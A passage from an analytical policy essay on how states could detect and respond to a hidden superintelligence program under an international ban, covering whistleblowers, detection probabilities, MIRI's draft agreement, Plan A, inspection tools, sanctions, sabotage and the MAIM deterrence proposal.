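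*Agents, defectors and whistleblowers.* People can reveal what a program is for, which photographs rarely show. If 500 people know about a program and each has a one-in-a-thousand chance of exposing it in a given year, there is a 39% chance that at least one will do so in the first year and a 92% chance within five. These figures assume that each person decides independently, but a state that frightens one employee into silence has probably frightened the others too. Informants can also be wrong, or lie for money or asylum.

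*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) suggests paying whistleblowers and guaranteeing asylum to their families. The US Securities and Exchange Commission already pays whistleblowers 10–30% of the penalties it collects, and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. Only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to advance frontier AI, so intelligence agencies could keep track of many of them. Secret programs become harder to find as AI systems take over the research, because fewer human employees means fewer people who might talk.

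Scher thinks AI research looks harder to detect than past weapons programs, because chips and data centers are its only inputs with much physical presence. He cites a finding that developers needed fewer than eight H100s for about half of the algorithmic innovations in two leading models, and he considers clusters that small effectively undetectable. However, many ideas that work in small experiments fail at scale. A program to build superintelligence, rather than just study it, will probably have to grow, and growth will make it more visible.

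### Combining the sources

No single source needs to be very good if there are several. When sources are independent, the chance that at least one finds the program is

1 − (miss rate of source 1 × miss rate of source 2 × …)

If three sources each have an independent 50% chance of finding a program, the chance that all three miss it is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 12.5%. The chance that at least one finds it is therefore 87.5%.

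That figure is too high if the sources tend to miss the same programs. Suppose half of all hidden programs are easy to spot and half are hard to spot, and each source finds 80% of the easy ones and 20% of the hard ones. Each source still finds half of all programs, but the three together find 99% of the easy ones and only 49% of the hard ones, which is 74% overall. In the worst case, all three find the same half, and the total stays at 50%.

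Satellite images, heat images and electricity data are likely to share a blind spot for small programs, because all three depend on the program being large and using a lot of power. A government that already has good satellites would therefore probably gain more from a better way of recruiting defectors than from another sensor. International inspectors largely missed Iraq's secret nuclear program before 1991 because it relied on sites that Iraq had not declared, so more visits to the declared sites would not have helped much.

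### Detection and breakout time

The chance of finding a hidden program before breakout depends on both the yearly chance of discovery and the breakout time. If the yearly chance is 30%, the program has a 70% chance of going undetected each year. The chance of finding it is 1 − 0.7², or 51%, over two years and 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or 97%, over ten. The table includes the breakout times of 3.1 and 5.5 years calculated earlier for 30-fold and 400-fold gaps in computing capacity.

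| Yearly chance of discovery | Within 2 years | Within 3.1 years | Within 5.5 years | Within 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 19% | 28% | 44% | 65% |
| 20% | 36% | 50% | 71% | 89% |
| 30% | 51% | 67% | 86% | 97% |
| 50% | 75% | 88% | 98% | 99.9% |

If *Introducing Plan A* is right that a hidden program would need more than a decade, even mediocre detection would probably find it in time. But if a more efficient method cut that to two years, a 30% chance of detection each year would give only about a 51% chance of finding the program before it finished.

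Other states also have to discover the program early enough to act. If they need a year to confirm the finding and respond, they have to find a program with a breakout time of 5.5 years within 4.5 years. The chance of doing so is 80%, down from the 86% in the table. With a breakout time of two years, the chance falls from 51% to 30%.

The table treats each year's chance of discovery as independent of earlier years, which repeats the blind-spot mistake. A program that has stayed hidden through three years of searching is probably better hidden than average. Suppose half of all programs have a 55% yearly chance of discovery and the other half have a 5% chance. The average in the first year is still 30%, but the average chance of discovery over ten years is 70%, compared with 97% if every program had a 30% yearly chance. But a program that has to expand as it approaches superintelligence may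 become easier to find in its last years.

### False alarms and silence

Searchers will sometimes suspect an innocent rival. How seriously a government should take an alarm depends on how often its detection system raises false ones and how suspicious it already was. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, combines the two.

If 500 of 10,000rivals that signed the ban (5%) were cheating, a system that detects 80% of cheaters would raise 400 correct alarms. If it wrongly accused 5% of the 9,500 honest rivals, it would raise 475 false alarms, so only 400 of the 875 alarms (46%) would be correct. Of the 9,125 rivals that set off no alarm, 100 (about 1%) would be cheating.

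| Suspicion beforehand | After an alarm | After no alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 14% | 0.2% |
| 5% | 46% | 1% |
| 20% | 80% | 5% |
| 50% | 94% | 17% |

Finding no evidence of a secret program is reassuring only if the search was likely to detect one. If the system detected 30% of cheaters instead of 80%, finding nothing would lower the estimated probability that a rival is cheating from 5% to only 3.7%, or from 50% to only 42%. A government that already distrusts its rival could find nothing for years and still reasonably feel unsafe.

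Occasional false alarms are nearly certain under a long ban. If the false-alarm rate is 5% a year, the chance of at least one false alarm over ten years is 40%. If both sides resumed development at the first alarm, the ban would have a 40% chance of collapsing within a decade even if nobody cheated.

False alarms about buildings are much easier to clear up than false alarms about governments. In one sample that Parshall used, only 6 of 796 large commercial buildings drew power as steadily as a set of AI chips would. If the same share (0.8%) applied to all 943,000 American commercial buildings that use at least as much power as a 16-chip site, about 7,500 would raise false alarms. Inspectors could visit them all in a few months if they worked at the rate of the US workplace safety agency, which makes about 30,000 inspections a year. A model of the national building stock gave a far lower share,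 close to zero.

*PLA Daily translation reflections on warfare brought by AGI* (2026), which introduces an article from a Chinese military newspaper, warns that the United States risks escalating needlessly if it overestimates China's ambitions for AGI, and being unpleasantly surprised if it underestimates China's strategic awareness.

### A building site in Beijing

Ambiguous evidence can prove little, as one published suspicion about China shows. The Chinese military is building a complex southwest of Beijing that covers about 1,500 acres, ten times the size of the Pentagon. Webster, a senior fellow at the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, suggests in *Beijing Military City may be top cover for a covert AGI program* that the complex could hide a huge data center. Webster cites the site's size and heavy security, signs of underground construction, and a nearby lake that could supply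 cooling water.

Webster also says that a preliminary, non-specialist search found no public evidence of large-scale AI computing at the site, but that China would try to hide the evidence if it had such a program. The ordinary explanation is that the site is a military headquarters. According to Grey Dynamics' *China’s Military Ambition Seen in World’s Largest Command Center*, military experts expect it to replace the army's command center in the Western Hills.

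Headquarters are also large, guarded and partly underground, so these features are only weak evidence of a hidden AI program. Suppose every site that hid such a program had them, and so did 80% of ordinary headquarters. Someone who began with a 5% suspicion that a site hid a program should then raise it to about 6%.

The lack of evidence of computing should lower the probability of a hidden program again. Webster is right that concealment could explain the lack, but it would make no difference to the probability only if a public search had no chance of finding a real data center. If the search had a 30% chance of finding one, the probability falls to 4.4%, slightly below where it started. With a 10% chance, which may be fairer to a brief look by a non-specialist, it falls to 5.6%. The article is a decent reason for an intelligence agency to look harder at the site, even though it gives almost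 no grounds for believing that the program exists.

### Published estimates

People who study detection seldom estimate the probability that a hidden program would be found. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) concludes that chip tracking, whistleblowers and short-notice inspections would make it "highly unlikely" that a training run spread over tens of thousands of small sites could stay secret, but it gives no number. Rahman thinks no single tool would defeat a determined state, but that the tools together would restore the ability to monitor one. A member of the MIRI team guesses that between 10,000 and 500,000 H100e would escape monitoring, but says nobody knows. The top of that range is as large as the whole hidden program in the AI Futures Project's scenario.

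Koopmanschap and Barten are more cautious. They think facilities of 10,000 H100e or more are mostly detectable if nobody tries to hide them. They can't rule out deliberately hidden facilities of 10,000 to 100,000 H100e, though they think one at the top of that range would be difficult to hide. They acknowledge that their 10,000 figure rests on a single open study, and that intelligence agencies may do better.

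Parshall gives the most precise figures. A training run of 10²⁶ operations, a few times the size of Llama 3.1 405B's, would need about 130 sites with 16 chips each to finish within two years. About 235,000 places in the United States use enough power that such a site would not stand out in their electricity bills. If inspectors visited about 2,650 of these places at random each year, they would have a 95% chance of finding at least one site within two years. They would have visited about 2.3% of the places by then, so the chance of missing all 130 sites would be 0.977¹³⁰, or about 5%. A run one-tenth as large would need only 13 sites, and the same chance of finding one would require about 24,000 visits a year.

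The calculation can be this precise because Parshall counts buildings and assumes everything else, including that an inspector who visits the right building always finds the chips. It is good evidence that a country can police its own territory at a tolerable cost, but much weaker evidence that a state would be caught if it were cheating itself.

The AI Futures Project's forecasters gave a state program a 10% chance of reaching expert level undetected. That estimate rests on judgment, and they say that members of their team had different intuitions. They think other governments would very likely discover a program with 500,000 chips. One critic of their plan puts the chance that spies would uncover a hidden program at over 70%, also without a calculation. These people broadly agree that detection is more likely than not, but they have read the same few papers, and nobody has tested those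 papers against a real hidden AI program.

### Whether AI helps hiders or seekers

Better AI could make any of these estimates obsolete. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (Allison and Herzog, 2025) is the closest thing to a formal treatment, though it concerns nuclear weapons. It gives hiders and seekers a score each and lets both improve over ten years. Seekers start at 50 and hiders at 20. AI and other commercial technology raise the hiders' score smoothly toward a ceiling of 120, while the seekers' score rises in occasional steps, because governments have usually improved their monitoring only after a crisis.

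Allison and Herzog assume a 5% chance each year that some state starts a secret weapons program. In some versions of the model, that chance rises as much as fourfold once hiders are well ahead. The table gives the probability of at least one undetected program within ten years.

| How fast the hiders' technology doubles | Ordinary monitoring | Ordinary monitoring, more attempts when hiders lead | Early crash program to improve monitoring, more attempts when hiders lead |
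|---|---|---|---|
| Every 3 years | 16% | 16% | About 0% |
| About every 2 years | 23% | 30% | 12% |
| Every 7 months | 33% | 76% | 59% |

The first column understates how often detection fails, because most of the time nobody tries to cheat. The model has an average of half an attempt per decade. Dividing the expected number of undetected programs by that figure gives the share of attempts that go undetected, which is 34% in the slowest case and 80% in the fastest. The share would be about 10% if international nuclear inspectors met their usual target.

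Allison and Herzog describe the model as a way of organizing the question, not a prediction, and its most alarming result mostly follows from the scores they chose. Even the crash program raises the seekers' score only to 82, so hiders who approach 120 are bound to win. They also claim that raising the minimum chance of detection from 10% to 15% would halve the risk in the fastest cases, but their formula gives a reduction of only about 6%.

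The finding about timing is more reliable. When the hiders' technology was growing quickly, making an improvement in monitoring two years earlier reduced the risk more than making the improvement twice as large. This supports building the monitoring system for a superintelligence ban before AI gets much better.

It is unclear how much of the rest applies to AI. Nuclear inspectors can concentrate on uranium and plutonium, which are hard to make without large plants or detectable emissions, whereas an AI program needs only chips and electricity. But Koopmanschap and Barten note that a handful of companies make the most advanced chips and the machines that produce them. If governments track every new chip, they only have to search for chips made before the ban. A ban that worked would also slow the growth of AI, and with it the hiders' main advantage, although a successful hidden program might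 then have better AI than the people looking for it.

### How much detection is enough

Combining these yearly figures with Gan's payoffs can answer the original objection. The table gives the required confidence for each figure, counting any discovery before breakout as timely.

| Yearly chance of discovery | Breakout in 2 years | 3.1 years | 5.5 years | 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | No confidence is enough | No confidence is enough | 46% | 16% |
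| 20% | 74% | 33% | 12% | 3% |
| 30% | 32% | 15% | 5% | Under 1% |
| 50% | 10% | 4% | Under 1% | Under 1% |

The objection holds in the top left corner of the table, where a state should cheat even if it trusts its rival completely. Elsewhere, a small doubt about the rival is not enough to justify cheating. With a 30% yearly chance of discovery and a breakout time of 5.5 years, a state should comply even if it thinks its rival is 90% likely to be cheating. In this model, a single alarm should not change its mind either. After an alarm, the government that began with a 5% suspicion still thinks its rival is 54% likely to be honest, which is more trust than it needs for compliance in every cell with a percentage except the one marked 74%.

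In Roussel and colleagues' model, the required confidence was higher, at 79%, when catastrophe was twice as bad as a safe victory was good and the winner took everything. A government with those preferences would comply after a clean report and cheat after an alarm, so the rate of false alarms would matter a great deal.

Deterrence also depends on how much a cheater expects to gain. Parshall uses a standard result from the theory of inspections, in which cheating pays only if

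chance of being caught < gain / (gain + penalty)

Gan's payoffs give the 32% threshold found earlier. A government that expects a decisive strategic advantage may think the gain from cheating is nine times the penalty, which raises the threshold to 90%. A search with a 30% chance of success each year takes about six and a half years to reach a 90% cumulative chance of finding the program, and a search with a 50% yearly chance takes a little over three.

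## Mutual inspection of laboratories, data centers and military sites

A government can use satellites and spies without its rival's cooperation. It can learn much more if the rival lets inspectors in, but the rival will want the same access in return.

An honest state has another reason to accept inspectors. In an assurance game, two states that both prefer mutual compliance may still cheat because neither is sure enough that the other will comply. If inspections let each state prove it had no hidden program, neither would have a reason to start one.

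A refusal to admit inspectors is stronger evidence of cheating when fewer honest states would also refuse. Suppose a government thinks there is a 5% chance that a rival is cheating, and that 90% of cheaters would turn inspectors away. If 30% of honest states would do the same to protect unrelated secrets, a refusal raises the chance of cheating to only 14%. If just 5% of honest states would refuse, it rises to 49%. Inspections that protect a host's other secrets give honest states less reason to refuse, so a refusal becomes better evidence of cheating.

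### The terms of MIRI's draft

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, which MIRI published in November 2025, would put an Executive Council in charge, with the United States and China as its first members. The council would act only by consensus, and a technical body under it would run the tracking and inspections. Other countries would join later.

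The draft bans training an AI with more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations and requires approval for training runs that use between 10²² and 10²⁴. Smaller runs need no approval. Further training of models that existed before the agreement has a separate limit of 10²³ operations, because nobody can recall models that the public could already download.

These limits are strict. The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations, three times the proposed maximum. MIRI's *Summary* of the draft cites an estimate that developers had trained about 30 models with more than 10²⁵ operations by 2025. Before a run that needs approval, the developer must submit all its code and data. An American and a Chinese inspector must both be at the site and approve the run in writing.

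Within 120 days, each country must move every chip cluster larger than 16 H100-equivalents into declared facilities. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, and a well-funded university laboratory might own that many. Each country keeps a register of the chips' locations and serial numbers, updates it every 90 days and gives 14 days' notice before moving any. Broken chips stay on the register until inspectors confirm their destruction. Inspectors also monitor the factories that make new chips.

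The limit of 16 chips follows from the training limits. The table gives MIRI's figures for how long clusters of different sizes would take to reach each training limit with the chips running at half their top speed.

| Number of H100s | Time to reach 10²² operations | Time to reach 10²⁴ operations |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 7 days | 2 years |
| 1,000 | 2.8 hours | 12 days |
| 100,000 | Under 2 minutes | 2.8 hours |

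A cluster small enough to escape monitoring would need two years to reach the banned level, but a large data center could reach it in an afternoon. Yearly visits to large sites would therefore be almost useless, and the draft requires continuous monitoring.

The draft restricts research on more efficient training methods, better AI chips, and ways of training a model across many scattered sites. To check compliance, American and Chinese officials would interview researchers, monitor where they work, and place auditors in high-risk organizations. MIRI estimates that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical researchers, and that the critical ones probably number in the hundreds. An auditor in a laboratory would have a good chance of noticing a team working on a forbidden topic. But MIRI concedes that an effort to develop a different kind of AI might involve only a few people with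 ordinary computers.

A country that suspects a hidden program can request a challenge inspection, a visit at short notice to a site of its choosing. The host must open the site within 24 hours of the council's approval, and each country must accept up to 20 such visits a year. The weakness is that the council's approval must be unanimous, so China or the United States could veto an inspection on its own territory.

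MIRI modeled this procedure on the Chemical Weapons Convention, which gives each member the right to request an inspection of any site in another member's territory. The present wording lets a guilty government veto an inspection, though the veto would be evidence against it. A government that fears a hidden program would be better served by a rule that an inspection goes ahead unless both powers agree to cancel it.

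MIRI's draft acknowledges that leaders may one day have to weigh the risk that a covert project succeeds against the risk of abandoning the agreement and building superintelligence themselves.

### The terms of Plan A

The AI Futures Project's Plan A allows far more AI than MIRI's draft, so its inspectors have a harder job. *Introducing Plan A* describes three steps:

1. The United States and China take joint control of new chips. They tell chip designers and factories to supply only licensed customers, and each sends auditors to check.
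2. They draw up a shared record of where existing chips are, using customer records and the visibility of large data centers.
3. They move the chips to licensed data centers, called "whitesites", where each side's auditors can inspect the other's.

The first step is feasible because so few companies make advanced chips. The Taiwanese company TSMC has about 90% of the market for manufacturing the most advanced processors, and only the Dutch company ASML makes a machine that such factories need. China has a smaller supply chain of its own, so American auditors would also have to work inside Chinese factories.

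The third step is harder. MIRI's draft would ban any very large training run, whatever its purpose. Plan A would let companies train powerful systems up to a shared limit, so its auditors would need to know both that a large run is happening and what it is producing.

The monitoring hardware would be cheap by industry standards. Rodriguez and Cox, in a summary of a podcast episode about Plan A, put its initial cost at less than $10 billion. Alibaba alone has announced more than five times that sum for its AI roadmap. The hardware would also add 0.1% to 1% to the cost of each new data center. Each country would regulate its own companies, and the others would check the results.

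The United States would give up more than China because it would lose its lead. MIRI lists that loss among the drawbacks of its own draft, along with the risk that inspections leak sensitive information. *Introducing Plan A* suggests that China has an extra reason to accept because it is behind, and an enforced tie is better than losing.

Both designs let each power send its own inspectors. A government that expects its rival to cheat is unlikely to be satisfied with a certificate from a neutral agency, so MIRI's draft also requires the technical body to pass everything it learns to both governments unfiltered.

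### What inspectors might learn

The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman identify the main theoretical obstacle to mutual inspection in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020). They argue that inspection has to reveal enough to prove compliance without revealing so much that it endangers the inspected state. Without enough access, neither side can trust the other, but a state may prefer an arms race to inspections that expose too much. An inspector checking a bunker for AI chips, for example, might also learn where the backup generators are, which would help an enemy plan to bomb it.

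The risk of a leak depends partly on the size of the secret. Engineers can restrict how fast information could leak out of a monitored room. At 1,000 bits a second, copying a model with a trillion parameters, stored at eight bits each, would take about 250 years. But a one-megabyte description of a new training method would take a little over two hours, and a list of 1,000 military targets, at 100 bytes each, would take 13 minutes. AI models are therefore much easier to protect than the algorithms behind them or the military data they work with.

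In *Dual Use Deception* (2023), Vaynman and Tristan Volpe explain why inspections expose more secrets for some technologies than for others. According to Katzke and Futerman's summary, the two factors are how easily an inspector can tell military uses from civilian ones, and how widely the technology has spread through the armed forces and the economy. If the uses look alike, inspectors need to see more. If the technology is everywhere, they come across more secrets. Arms control is easiest for a weapon that looks unlike any civilian technology and is found in only a few places. AI in general is close to the opposite extreme.

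*Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), a University of Oxford report by Harack and colleagues, lists the same tradeoff among the main challenges. They add that the burden of proof is lopsided when a state has to prove a negative. No number of clean inspections can prove that a state has no secret data center, though finding one is enough to prove a violation. They still think verifying AI agreements may be workable.

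### Whether superintelligence is a special case

Katzke and Futerman agree that arms control for AI in general would probably fail, but argue that superintelligence is an exception. A project to build it would need the largest data centers, so inspectors could tell it apart from most civilian AI. Since nobody has built a superintelligence, no army or economy depends on one. They think fairly minor precautions, such as keeping large training clusters away from the chips that run military AI, would protect most secrets.

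Katzke and Futerman's point about telling projects apart is convincing for a strict ban like MIRI's, because an inspector who finds a run above 10²⁴ operations does not need to know its purpose. It is less convincing for Plan A, under which companies may legally train systems at the level of top human experts, because a superintelligence project would look like one of theirs for most of its duration. Katzke and Futerman also concede that control would become harder if better algorithms or scattered training sites removed the need for enormous data centers.

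The argument that superintelligence is not yet in use has a larger gap. Inspectors have to examine chips, and military and intelligence agencies are buying a lot of them. The Trump administration has reportedly approved $9 billion for AI chips and data centers for American intelligence agencies, including the CIA and the NSA. If the agencies spent half of that on chips at 2025 prices, they could buy about 144,000 H100s, enough to pass MIRI's limit of 10²⁴ operations in about two hours. The agencies want the chips for classified intelligence work and would be very reluctant to let a rival observe it.

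Separating training from military use is also becoming harder. According to The Daily Perspective's *Pentagon's plan to feed classified secrets into AI models* (2026), the Pentagon plans to train its own models on classified intelligence, instead of only using existing models to answer questions about it. Under MIRI's draft, a developer must show inspectors the training data for any run above 10²² operations. The Pentagon would have to let foreign officials see its intelligence or keep each run below that threshold, which 16 H100s would reach in about a week. The draft allows exceptions for activities that the technical body considers safe, but China could veto them.

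Katzke and Futerman have a better argument about the stakes. They expect states to accept a fairly high risk of exposing some secrets because a superintelligence treaty would bring such a large benefit. Suppose that mutual inspection cuts the chance of a rival's secret success from 20% to 5%. If that success would mean total ruin, inspection is worthwhile as long as the loss of secrets does less than 15% as much damage as that ruin. People who raise the cheating objection are badly placed to call this loss of secrets too great, since they say that a rival's success would mean total ruin.

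Some secrets are nearly that valuable, however. If an enemy learned where a country's missile submarines were, it might be able to destroy them and the deterrent they provide. An AI system that helped plan the submarines' patrols would hold this information, and no sensible government would let a rival's inspectors examine it without strict limits on what they could see.

### Inside a secret site

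A government that fears a hidden program usually imagines it on a military base or at an intelligence agency, so inspectors who could visit only commercial data centers would miss the places that worry it most. MIRI's draft covers sensitive sites but allows monitoring there to be more automated, with less access for foreign inspectors. MIRI admits that other parties might find this unfair.

Arms-control negotiators call the usual compromise managed access. The host can cover equipment, close off rooms and choose the inspectors' route, as long as it finds another way to answer their question. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, inspectors monitored former missile factories from outside for 13 years. They could not enter, but they could weigh any departing vehicle large enough to carry a missile, and sometimes x-ray it.

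Suppose that Chinese inspectors want to check a data center belonging to an American intelligence agency. The two governments would first have to agree on a narrow question, because asking what the site does would expose far too much. The inspectors could instead ask whether it contains more than 16 H100-equivalents of unregistered chips, which would expose much less. They could measure the power going in and the heat coming out, then walk past covered racks of equipment. If the site has no large cluster, they don't need to learn anything else about it.

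If the agency does have AI chips, inspectors need to know whether the chips are training a new AI or running an existing one. They can get some idea without reading the agency's data. Racks of chips exchange fairly little information when running a model that answers questions in text, but training requires them to exchange enormous updates. If a sealed device limited each rack to 10 megabytes a second, sending one full update for a trillion-parameter model would take about 28 hours.

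Such a device would be far from perfect. Developers can compress the updates and send them less often, which by one rough estimate would leave training only about ten times slower than normal. The limit is also better suited to text than to video, which drones and satellites produce in large amounts.

Inspectors could also have a separate computer repeat a random sample of the site's work to check whether the results match. If the inspectors own the computer, they can see exactly which program ran, but the agency's secrets may leak. If the agency owns it, the secrets are safer, but the inspectors learn only things like how much data and computing each job used.

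Checking a small sample of a data center's jobs may be enough to detect forbidden training. A model needs about 2 megabytes of input to respond to a text somewhat longer than *War and Peace*. Resuming a large training run from where it stopped takes at least 10 terabytes, five million times as much, so it would be hard to disguise as an ordinary job. If inspectors checked one job in 1,000, a site that ran 5,000 forbidden jobs would have less than a 1% chance of escaping detection.

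A challenge inspection has to work differently, because the host has not agreed in advance to any monitoring devices. Under MIRI's draft, foreign officials can watch the site during the 24 hours before they enter, and can search people and vehicles leaving it. In a day, the host could stop a training run and erase the records, but probably could not move thousands of chips past a guarded gate. The inspectors might therefore find a large, undeclared, idle data center, which would itself be a violation because the chips should have been on the register.

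Inspections don't help if nobody suspects the building that houses the secret program. MIRI accepts that foreign intelligence services may be unable to see what happens inside military facilities, which is one reason its draft offers whistleblowers protection and asylum.

### Tools that exist and tools in development

The simplest inspection tools are already available. *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, from the Federation of American Scientists, describes satellite images as an independent layer of verification. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, inspectors could start counting chips and installing cameras immediately if governments let them in. The International Atomic Energy Agency already has more than 1,400 cameras and 23,000 seals at nuclear sites worldwide.

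Tools that show what chips are doing are less mature.

| Tool | What it would show | Progress so far |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on data flow between racks | That the chips are unlikely to be training a large model | Fairly simple to install, but little evidence on the largest training runs |
| Repeating samples of work | That the chips did the work the host declared | In development |
| Wiping the chips' memory | That no half-trained model remains on them | An early test took about 24 hours and left over 100 terabytes unwiped |
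| Cryptographic proofs | That the declared program ran, without revealing its secrets | Over a million times slower than the original work in a small experiment |
| Tamper-resistant devices on chips | Where the chips are and what they are doing, without constant visits | In development |

*Introducing Plan A* expects the monitoring technology for data centers to take one or two years to prepare. MIRI relies on a 2024 estimate that it would take two to five years to develop on-chip devices that could withstand a competent government, provided that the government would suffer badly if caught. More than a year after that estimate, MIRI's researchers knew of no significant progress. The two forecasts are compatible because Plan A can start with equipment installed around the chips, which is easier to add to existing data centers.

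The hardest task is checking how people use AI models that already exist. A state could obey every limit on training and still use thousands of copies of a legal model to work out how to build a better one. When MIRI's researchers wrote their draft in 2025, they did not think existing models were obviously capable enough to help much with such research. That judgment now looks out of date, since METR thinks AI is already speeding up research at Anthropic. If a ban began today, inspectors would need to monitor what models are doing as well as what developers are training.

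Inspecting the use of a text model means knowing something about the questions and answers, which an intelligence agency will want to keep secret. Under MIRI's draft, the owner must switch off any chips that inspectors cannot adequately check, and inspectors confirm that they stay off. A commercial data center could do this at a financial loss, but a government would find it much harder to accept for chips that its air defenses or intelligence analysts use every day.

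## What happens after a violation is found

Discovering a hidden program does not stop it. A government deciding whether to cheat will ask what other states could do to it, and how soon. If it expects only protests and some trade restrictions, it may go ahead even if it is certain it will be caught.

### Why detection alone does not deter

In the condition from inspection theory given earlier, let G now be the gain from successful cheating and F the penalty for getting caught. If discovery always ends the program, the threat of it deters cheating when

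detection probability > G / (G + F)

With a prize (G) of 10 and a penalty (F) of 5, the probability of detection has to exceed 67% to deter cheating. That threshold rises to 95% for a prize of 100 and 99.5% for a prize of 1,000. A decisive strategic advantage might be worth more to a government than any penalty its rivals could impose, and no inspectorate can promise near certainty. This is the most convincing form of the cheating objection. Tougher penalties help very little, because with a prize of 1,000, it would take a penalty of 500 to lower the threshold to 67%.

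The formula also overstates how well detection deters cheating, because it assumes that a program ends when others find it. If the response stops the program only with probability k, the threshold becomes G / (kG + F). The table keeps F at 5.

| Gain from success (G) | Response always stops the program | Response stops it 90% of the time | Response never stops it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 67% | 71% | Cheating always pays |
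| 40 | 89% | 98% | Cheating always pays |
| 100 | 95% | Cheating always pays | Cheating always pays |
| 1,000 | 99.5% | Cheating always pays | Cheating always pays |

In the last column, a state would cheat in full view of the inspectors, since it keeps the prize and merely pays the fine.

G is smaller for a cheater that takes loss of control seriously, but a frightened government will assume that its rival is reckless.

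A better reply is that a state can be safe from a rival even if deterrence fails. For that, other states must stop the rival's program before it succeeds, so finding the program and responding to it must together take less time than the rival needs to build superintelligence.

### A timeline

The program with a 400-fold gap in computing capacity would need about 5.5 years (66 months) to reach superintelligence. In this hypothetical case, a foreign intelligence agency notices it in month 40, and events then run as follows.

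| Step | Time taken | Finished by |
|---|---|---|
| Confirming the finding from a second source | 3 months | Month 43 |
| Sanctions and an ultimatum, which fail | 6 months | Month 49 |
| Preparing and carrying out sabotage | 5 months | Month 54 |
| Breakout, if nobody had intervened | | Month 66 |

The response takes 14 months and succeeds with a year to spare. By month 54, the program would have done only about a third of its work.

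With a shorter breakout time, the same response could easily come too late. The next table assumes that the chance of discovery is 30% each year and that sabotage always works.

| Breakout time | Chance of stopping it if sanctions come first | Chance if states go straight to sabotage |
|---|---|---|
| 5.5 years | 79% | 82% |
| 3.1 years | 50% | 58% |
| 2 years | 26% | 38% |

Trying sanctions first does almost no harm against a slow program, but the result is 12 percentage points worse against a fast one. A short breakout time therefore makes the program harder to stop and also pushes governments to skip the mild responses and act on weaker evidence.

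These figures affect the choice between complying and cheating. Suppose a state thinks there is a 10% chance that its rival will start a program with a breakout time of 5.5 years, and that nothing could deter it. Others would fail to stop such a program 21% of the time, so the rival's overall chance of success is about 2%. Starting a secret program with a 10% risk of disaster would be a terrible response. If the breakout time were two years, the rival's chance of success would be about 7%, still below the 10% risk of disaster. If the rival is certain to try, however, its chance of success is above 10% in both cases.

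### Sanctions and sabotage

The MIRI Technical Governance Team, which drafted MIRI's agreement, describes escalating "protective actions" against anyone credibly moving toward superintelligence, whether or not they signed. The parties would start with sanctions, then move to cyberattacks, and then seize or disable hardware. In extreme cases, they could destroy models and equipment while trying to limit harm to bystanders.

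Sanctions could work well against most countries, because nearly every country with many advanced chips depends on trade with the United States, China or both. They are much less promising against either superpower, which could presumably veto any official response, leaving its rival to act alone or with allies. Sanctions are also slow. North Korea, the team's example of how the world treats a country that defies its rules, built nuclear weapons despite crippling sanctions.

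Sabotage is quicker, and a government can deny it, but programs recover from it. If algorithmic efficiency triples every year, losing half its chips sets a program back about eight months. Losing 90% sets it back about two years, and losing 99% a little over four. The real delay would probably be longer, since a program with fewer chips can run fewer experiments, and those who found it are likely to attack it again.

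Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reach a similar conclusion without the arithmetic. They think sabotage could delay the most advanced systems but is unlikely to halt progress permanently, because better algorithms, better chips and training across scattered sites will eventually make big data centers unnecessary. They add that AI may improve surveillance enough to make covert sabotage steadily harder.

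### Mutual assured AI malfunction

In March 2025, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued that the threat of sabotage could restrain the AI powers even without a ban. They called this mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. Under MAIM, a state that makes an aggressive bid for AI dominance should expect its rivals to disable the project, first with covert cyberattacks and then with missiles if necessary. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think sabotage is easy enough that MAIM already describes relations between the great powers.

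Nuclear deterrence depends on retaliating after an attack. Hunter Ash objects that the victim of a superintelligence would have nothing left to retaliate with. MAIM avoids this objection because a state acts before its rival finishes building one, but this approach only works if the state acts in time. According to *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), countries have to be able to detect and respond to dangerous development faster than any one of them can break out, which is the same condition a ban has to meet.

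AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that rivals can't see each other's progress well enough for deterrence to work. Spies and satellites mostly track chips and data centers, but a breakthrough may come from a new algorithm. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which had cost far less to develop than competing American models, and senior officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations said it had surprised them. Progress may also come in bursts too short for anyone to confirm a report and plan an attack. At least a dozen American laboratories were working on frontier models, many of them across several sites. Spying to monitor a rival also looks the same as spying to steal its methods, so it could speed up the race.

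False alarms and missed violations are both dangerous. The essay imagines China stockpiling chips for a national cloud computing service, Washington mistaking this for a rush to build superintelligence, and American sabotage setting off retaliation. In the opposite case, American agencies miss a new kind of model and China builds superintelligence first. Each side would also know that the other might misread the evidence and attack, which gives both a reason to strike first.

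Hendrycks and colleagues anticipated some of this. They want states to develop ways to distinguish destabilizing projects from ordinary AI services, and they expect AI-assisted verification to help once development needs fewer chips. An AI Frontiers article responds that these tools don't exist yet and may come too late. It recommends that states track more indicators, including algorithms, talent and energy, and set clear thresholds for action.

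A ban addresses much of this critique. Without one, large AI projects are legal, and a rival has to judge how close each of them is to superintelligence. Under MIRI's draft, any undeclared cluster above 16 H100-equivalents is a violation, so other states can respond to it without knowing how far the project has progressed. They could also respond years before breakout, when a mild response might still be enough. Neither a ban nor MAIM helps with a breakthrough that needs only a handful of chips.

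### Strikes on data centers

Data centers are already military targets. In 2026, the United States and Iran attacked data centers in the Persian Gulf region, according to analysts cited by The Washington Times (2026). One of the buildings hit reportedly handled the banking transactions that paid Iran's Revolutionary Guards.

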